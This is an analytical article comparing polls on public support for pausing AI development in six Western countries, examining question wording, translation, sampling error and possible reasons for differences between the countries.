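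The description of AI may matter more than the arguments. In early 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities found 48% a few months later. The samples and answer scales also differed, but a 39-point gap is hard to explain without the difference in wording. Swapping one ordinary label for another seems to matter much less. GovAI's *Appendix C*, from a 2019 study of American opinion, reports experiments in which respondents gave much the same answers when the question used different terms, such as "AI" and "robots". Public First's "more powerful AI" is a plain description, milder than Verasight's reference to systems that outperform humans, and may have slightly lowered the share who supported a pause.

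All the pause experiments were run when AI was far weaker and a pause was a new idea. People who have since formed a firm opinion should be harder to sway with a phrase. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment shows that framing could still move opinion on regulation in 2025. But no one appears to have run a split-sample test of a pause question in 2025 or 2026, or to have randomly varied whether such a question mentions China.

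A pollster can also explain the issue instead of asking a short, neutral question. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, gave respondents background and arguments for and against each policy. It described experts' fear of uncontrollable AI, then added that other experts think the concerns are "exaggerated and an overreaction". Respondents then know much more about the issue than the public does, so the method is better at showing what people might think after a debate than what they think now.

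### Four languages

Public First had to ask its question in at least English, German, Spanish and French. Large academic surveys such as the European Social Survey have translators work independently, compare their versions and test the result before fieldwork. How Public First translated its question is unconfirmed, and a poll about that week's news may have left little time for checking.

"Good enough" is hard to translate. The French "assez bonne" can mean either "good enough" or "fairly good", which would be a strange reason for stopping. The German "ausreichend" means "sufficient", but it is also the lowest passing grade in German schools, so a translator who chose it would have made AI sound barely adequate.

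"Pause" is a safer word, but it still carries some risk. The epd article on YouGov's German poll describes the same proposal as a temporary halt, a pause and a slowdown. Молотов writes of slowing AI down in the headline and of a pause in the text. If the German version of the question used "Stopp", that probably lowered support somewhat, while a word for slowing down would have raised it somewhat.

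Pause questions have been asked in more than one language before. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of students at elite Chinese universities found weaker support for a pause than the American polls of 2023 did. The students differed from American adults in country, age and education as well as language, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of translation.

Most features of Public First's question would have pushed all six results the same way, but translation can create differences between countries where none exist. The highest and lowest pause shares are only 5.7 points apart, and a clumsily translated phrase could plausibly account for several of those points. But the French and American shares are within a point of each other, so the French version can't have had a large effect unless a real difference in opinion cancelled it. A pollster could test for such an effect by giving bilingual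 Canadians the English or French version at random and comparing their answers.

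## Why the countries might differ

Translation and sampling could explain part of the 5.7-point gap between the highest and lowest pause shares, but some of it may be a real difference of opinion. Other surveys have found much larger differences between the same countries. In surveys, English speakers are usually more pessimistic about AI than Western Europeans.

In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries, including all six in Public First's poll, how they felt about AI. In Britain and the United States, 38% to 39% had a negative view and 25% a positive one. Spaniards were the most positive, with 37% holding a positive view and 21% a negative one. Mandate, an international pollster, found a similar divide among nearly 14,000 people in the US, the UK and seven other European countries. According to the online magazine Social Europe, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought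 AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Mandate's fieldwork dates are unconfirmed, and it did not survey Canada.

The table adds two sources. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) reports whether people in 25 countries are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. A longer YouGov paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues reports how many people in the nine-country study thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, and how many thought the reverse.

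| Country | Pause share | More concerned / more excited (Pew Research Center) | Benefits outweigh risks / risks outweigh benefits (English and colleagues) | AI already harms society (Mandate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48% | 50% / 10% | 25% / 36% | 50% |
| Canada | 45.1–50.8% | 45% / 9% | 28% / 31% | not surveyed |
| United Kingdom | 45.1–50.8% | 39% / 13% | 28% / 31% | 46% |
| France | 48.3% | 35% / 15% | 31% / 27% | 35% (continental figure) |
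| Spain | 45.1–50.8% | 39% / 19% | 49% / 18% | 35% (continental figure) |
| Germany | 45.1–50.8% | 29% / 17% | 35% / 24% | 35% (continental figure) |

The share of people supporting a pause has been published for only two countries, the United States and France, and these figures don't fit the pattern of greater concern going with greater support. Americans were 15 points more likely than the French to be mainly concerned about AI, but support for a pause was almost identical in the two countries. Sampling error could hide an American lead of about 3 points, but not one of 15.

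Support for a pause could still follow concern about risk in the other four countries. The UK or Canada may have the highest pause share and Germany or Spain the lowest, and Germans and Spaniards were the least likely to see a serious risk to humanity. But the balance of benefits over risks varies by 42 points, from +31 in Spain to −11 in the United States, while the pause shares differ by less than 6 points. Whatever makes Spaniards more positive than Americans about AI has little effect on whether they want a pause.

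One likely reason is that people think of different things when they answer. When the question is about AI in daily life, they think of chatbots and homework, and when it is about more powerful AI, they think of that week's warnings. Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) ("Germans want more AI safety"), a November press release, shows that the same public can both welcome AI and fear it. Nearly half of Germans feared that AI could wipe out humanity, but most saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, and 92% wanted an emergency off switch for every AI system. Bitkom represents the German digital industry, so it had little reason to exaggerate the fear.

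Spaniards were the most positive about AI in YouGov's surveys, but 73% of them put effective regulation ahead of free development. The figure was 78% in Britain, 71% in the United States and 59% in Germany.

Even in 2025, people in the Western countries gave fairly similar answers about catastrophe itself. When YouGov let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, between 9% and 16% in each of the nine countries included AI. English and colleagues conclude that these publics seem "unlikely to consider it an existential threat". That goes too far, because someone who was also afraid of AI could easily have filled all three places with nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

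The older surveys may also be out of date. Between the summer of 2025 and September 2026, French opinion could have become as negative about AI as American opinion. English and colleagues suggest that English-speaking countries may be an early warning for the rest of Europe, but this can't be checked without a survey question repeated over time in France.

### What six countries can show

Suppose Politico published all six pause shares tomorrow. A researcher could rank the countries by pause share, rank them again by some possible cause, such as distrust of regulators, and measure how well the two orders agree. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

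ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here *d* is the difference between a country's two ranks and *n* is the number of countries. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Six countries can be ranked in 720 orders. To pass the usual 95% test, two rankings need a ρ of at least 0.886, and only 12 of the 720 orders match a given ranking that closely. These are the identical order and those that differ from it by one swap of neighbouring countries, or by two separate swaps of this kind. A real but partial cause would usually fail this test. Even Pew's and YouGov's questions in the table, which measure nearly the same thing, give a ρ of 0.88 when the six countries are ranked by the balance of opinion on each, just below the threshold.

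It is also easy to mistake a coincidence for an explanation. Someone who tried 20 unrelated national traits, such as church attendance and coffee consumption, would have about an even chance of finding at least one that passed the test.

Sampling noise makes the differences between countries even harder to explain. With 2,000 respondents per country, sampling error gives each country's share favoring a pause a variance of about 1.25 squared percentage points, or 2.1 with a design effect of 1.7. From what is known of the six reported shares, the variance among them must be between about 3.3 and 6.5. Chance could therefore account for between a fifth and two-thirds of the variation between countries.

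Even a perfect match wouldn't establish a cause, because countries differ in many ways. In the United States, for example, people speak English, argue about data centres and distrust their regulators, and the leading AI companies are based there. Six countries are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Comparing people within a country would be much more useful, for example to see whether Canadians who distrust their government choose the Pause option more often than other Canadians. Public First surveyed enough people to make this comparison, provided it asked them about trust.

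The explanations below can still fail a weaker test, which is whether they fit what is already known.

| Country | Pause share | Trust own country to regulate AI | Trust the US to regulate AI | Use AI weekly in personal life | Equally concerned and excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48% | 44% | 44% | 37% | 38% |
| Canada | 45.1–50.8% | 64% | 33% | 37% | 45% |
| United Kingdom | 45.1–50.8% | 57% | 37% | 23% | 46% |
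| France | 48.3% | 47% | 21% | about 25% | 49% |
| Spain | 45.1–50.8% | 55% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Germany | 45.1–50.8% | 70% | 33% | unconfirmed | 53% |

The figures for weekly use come from English and colleagues and the others from Pew Research Center.

### Trust in regulators

Trust in government to control AI probably doesn't have a large effect on a country's support for a pause. People with more of this trust have less reason to want AI stopped, so a large effect should make support highest in the US and France, where trust is lowest. Support is highest in the UK, Germany, Spain or Canada, and at least 55% of people in each of those countries trust their own regulators. Trust may still have a slight effect, because the top country's lead over France is small enough to be chance.

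The explanation fits better within the United States. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report that 54% of Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Harris voters were 14 points more likely than Trump voters to choose a pause. But Americans answered the trust question in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, and in most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting. The American split may therefore reflect views of the president more than views of AI.

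Trust could also be a result of liking AI. In France, 63% of people who were mainly excited about it trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 35% of those who were mainly concerned. In Germany the figures were 78% and 56%.

American regulators may matter more to people outside the United States than their own regulators do, since American companies build most of the leading models. Only 21% of French respondents trusted the US to regulate AI, the lowest share in the six countries and less than half the share in the United States. Yet support for a pause was no higher in France than in the United States.

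### Use of AI

Social Europe's article interprets lower AI use in Britain and the US than in Spain as a sign of scepticism. In Mandate's survey, 37% of Britons and 47% of Americans used a chatbot every week, compared with 65% of Spaniards.

YouGov's surveys from late 2025 make it unsafe to generalise that English speakers use AI least. Americans and Canadians used it in their personal lives nearly as often as Spaniards did, and considerably more often than the French. Mandate and YouGov both found much higher use in Spain than in Britain. Their questions also differed, since Mandate's were about chatbots and YouGov's were about AI in general.

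AI use also does not predict support for a pause in the one pair of countries that can be compared. Weekly use was about 12 points higher in the United States than in France, but the same share of people supported a pause. Even if use and support were linked, the direction of cause would be unclear, because using AI may make people less afraid of it, or people who are afraid may avoid it. English and colleagues lean towards avoidance, because two-thirds of the French say they know a great deal or a fair amount about AI but only about a quarter use it weekly.

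### The American debate

American companies issued the warnings of September 2026, and President Trump dismissed them. If hearing the warnings made people want a pause, support for one should have been highest in the United States, unless Trump's dismissal cancelled the effect there.

However, the story spread abroad quickly. Público's *El CEO de Anthropic pide "bajar el ritmo" de desarrollo* (2026) reported Amodei's essay to Spanish readers on the day it appeared. Two days later, a Quebec radio station's press review, 104.7 Outaouais' *Sondages*, covered Trump's refusal to slow AI down. British and German pollsters also published results that week with the warnings in mind. Reuters measured how many Americans followed the news, but no one appears to have done so in the other countries.

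Coverage abroad could also have a different slant. *¿Se puede 'frenar' la IA?* ("Can AI be 'slowed down'?"; del Castillo, 2026), an article on the Spanish news site elDiario.es, asked why the rest of the world distrusts Silicon Valley's plan and who should decide the pace. A Spanish reader might have come away wanting a pause, or suspecting that the Americans wanted one for their own benefit.

Canada's results could help test whether the language of people's news affects their views, because Quebec gets much of its news in French. Quebec has about 22% of Canada's population, so Public First probably interviewed around 440 people there. The margin of error on a comparison with the other provinces would be about 5 points, small enough to detect a large language effect, though the translation of the poll's questions would make the result harder to interpret.

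Social Europe's article suggests that longer exposure matters as well. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, two to three times the share in European countries. The article adds that Europe has not yet had a wave of job losses attributed to AI. These are reasonable explanations of why Americans think AI is already doing harm, but they are less convincing for Britain, where almost as many people think so. People also seem to worry about jobs even without layoffs. In 2025, 66% of Britons told YouGov that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and this was the most common answer in all nine countries surveyed.

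### Neutral answers and "don't know"

Social Europe's article describes Europeans as undecided. In Mandate's survey, 44% of the French and 41% of Germans gave a neutral answer or said "don't know" about AI's merits. These figures combine people who have a balanced opinion with people who have no opinion.

The French and Germans seem to prefer the middle answer rather than lack an opinion. In Pew's survey, 53% of Germans and 49% of the French were equally concerned and excited about AI, compared with 38% of Americans, and no more than 3% in any of the six countries failed to answer. Only 8% of the French said they were not sure whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI, the lowest share of the six.

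Public First's poll offered no middle option, so people who would have picked one had to choose a side or answer "Undecided". In France they apparently chose a side, since the Undecided share was no higher there than in the United States. Differences in how readily people say "don't know" therefore can't explain why the two countries have the same pause share.

Differences in how people answer surveys may still distort the general comparisons. Pew interviewed people by telephone in Canada and the four European countries but mostly online in the United States, and people tend to sound a little more positive when talking to an interviewer. That could exaggerate how gloomy Americans are, but it can't be the whole explanation, because YouGov found the same gloom with its own panels.

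### Six countries and the rest of the world

The six countries are all rich and Western, and they have about 8% of the world's people. People elsewhere may feel much more positive about AI. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, though the three exceptions are unconfirmed. In 25 of the 37, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. YouGov's surveys, by contrast, found more negative than positive views in three of Public First's six countries: the United States, Britain and, narrowly, France.

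Pew's results look almost opposite to Gallup's, with concern ahead of excitement in 23 of 25 countries. The wording probably explains much of this, since a person can feel positive about AI and still be more concerned than excited. But these six countries were also towards the worried end in Pew's data. The share who were mainly concerned was above the 25-country median of 34% in all of them except Germany, while in South Korea it was only 16%.

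A question about pausing AI would puzzle many people in some countries. Pew found that 49% of Kenyans, 43% of Indonesians and 35% of Indians had heard or read nothing at all about AI, compared with 14% or fewer in each of the six countries in the Public First poll. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, warns against generalising its findings to other regions.

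A pause might still be popular elsewhere. Spaniards like AI more than most Westerners do, yet more of them chose to pause it than to continue. Gallup's figures suggest that Indians and Nigerians might not answer as Canadians did, but the figures don't show which option they would choose.
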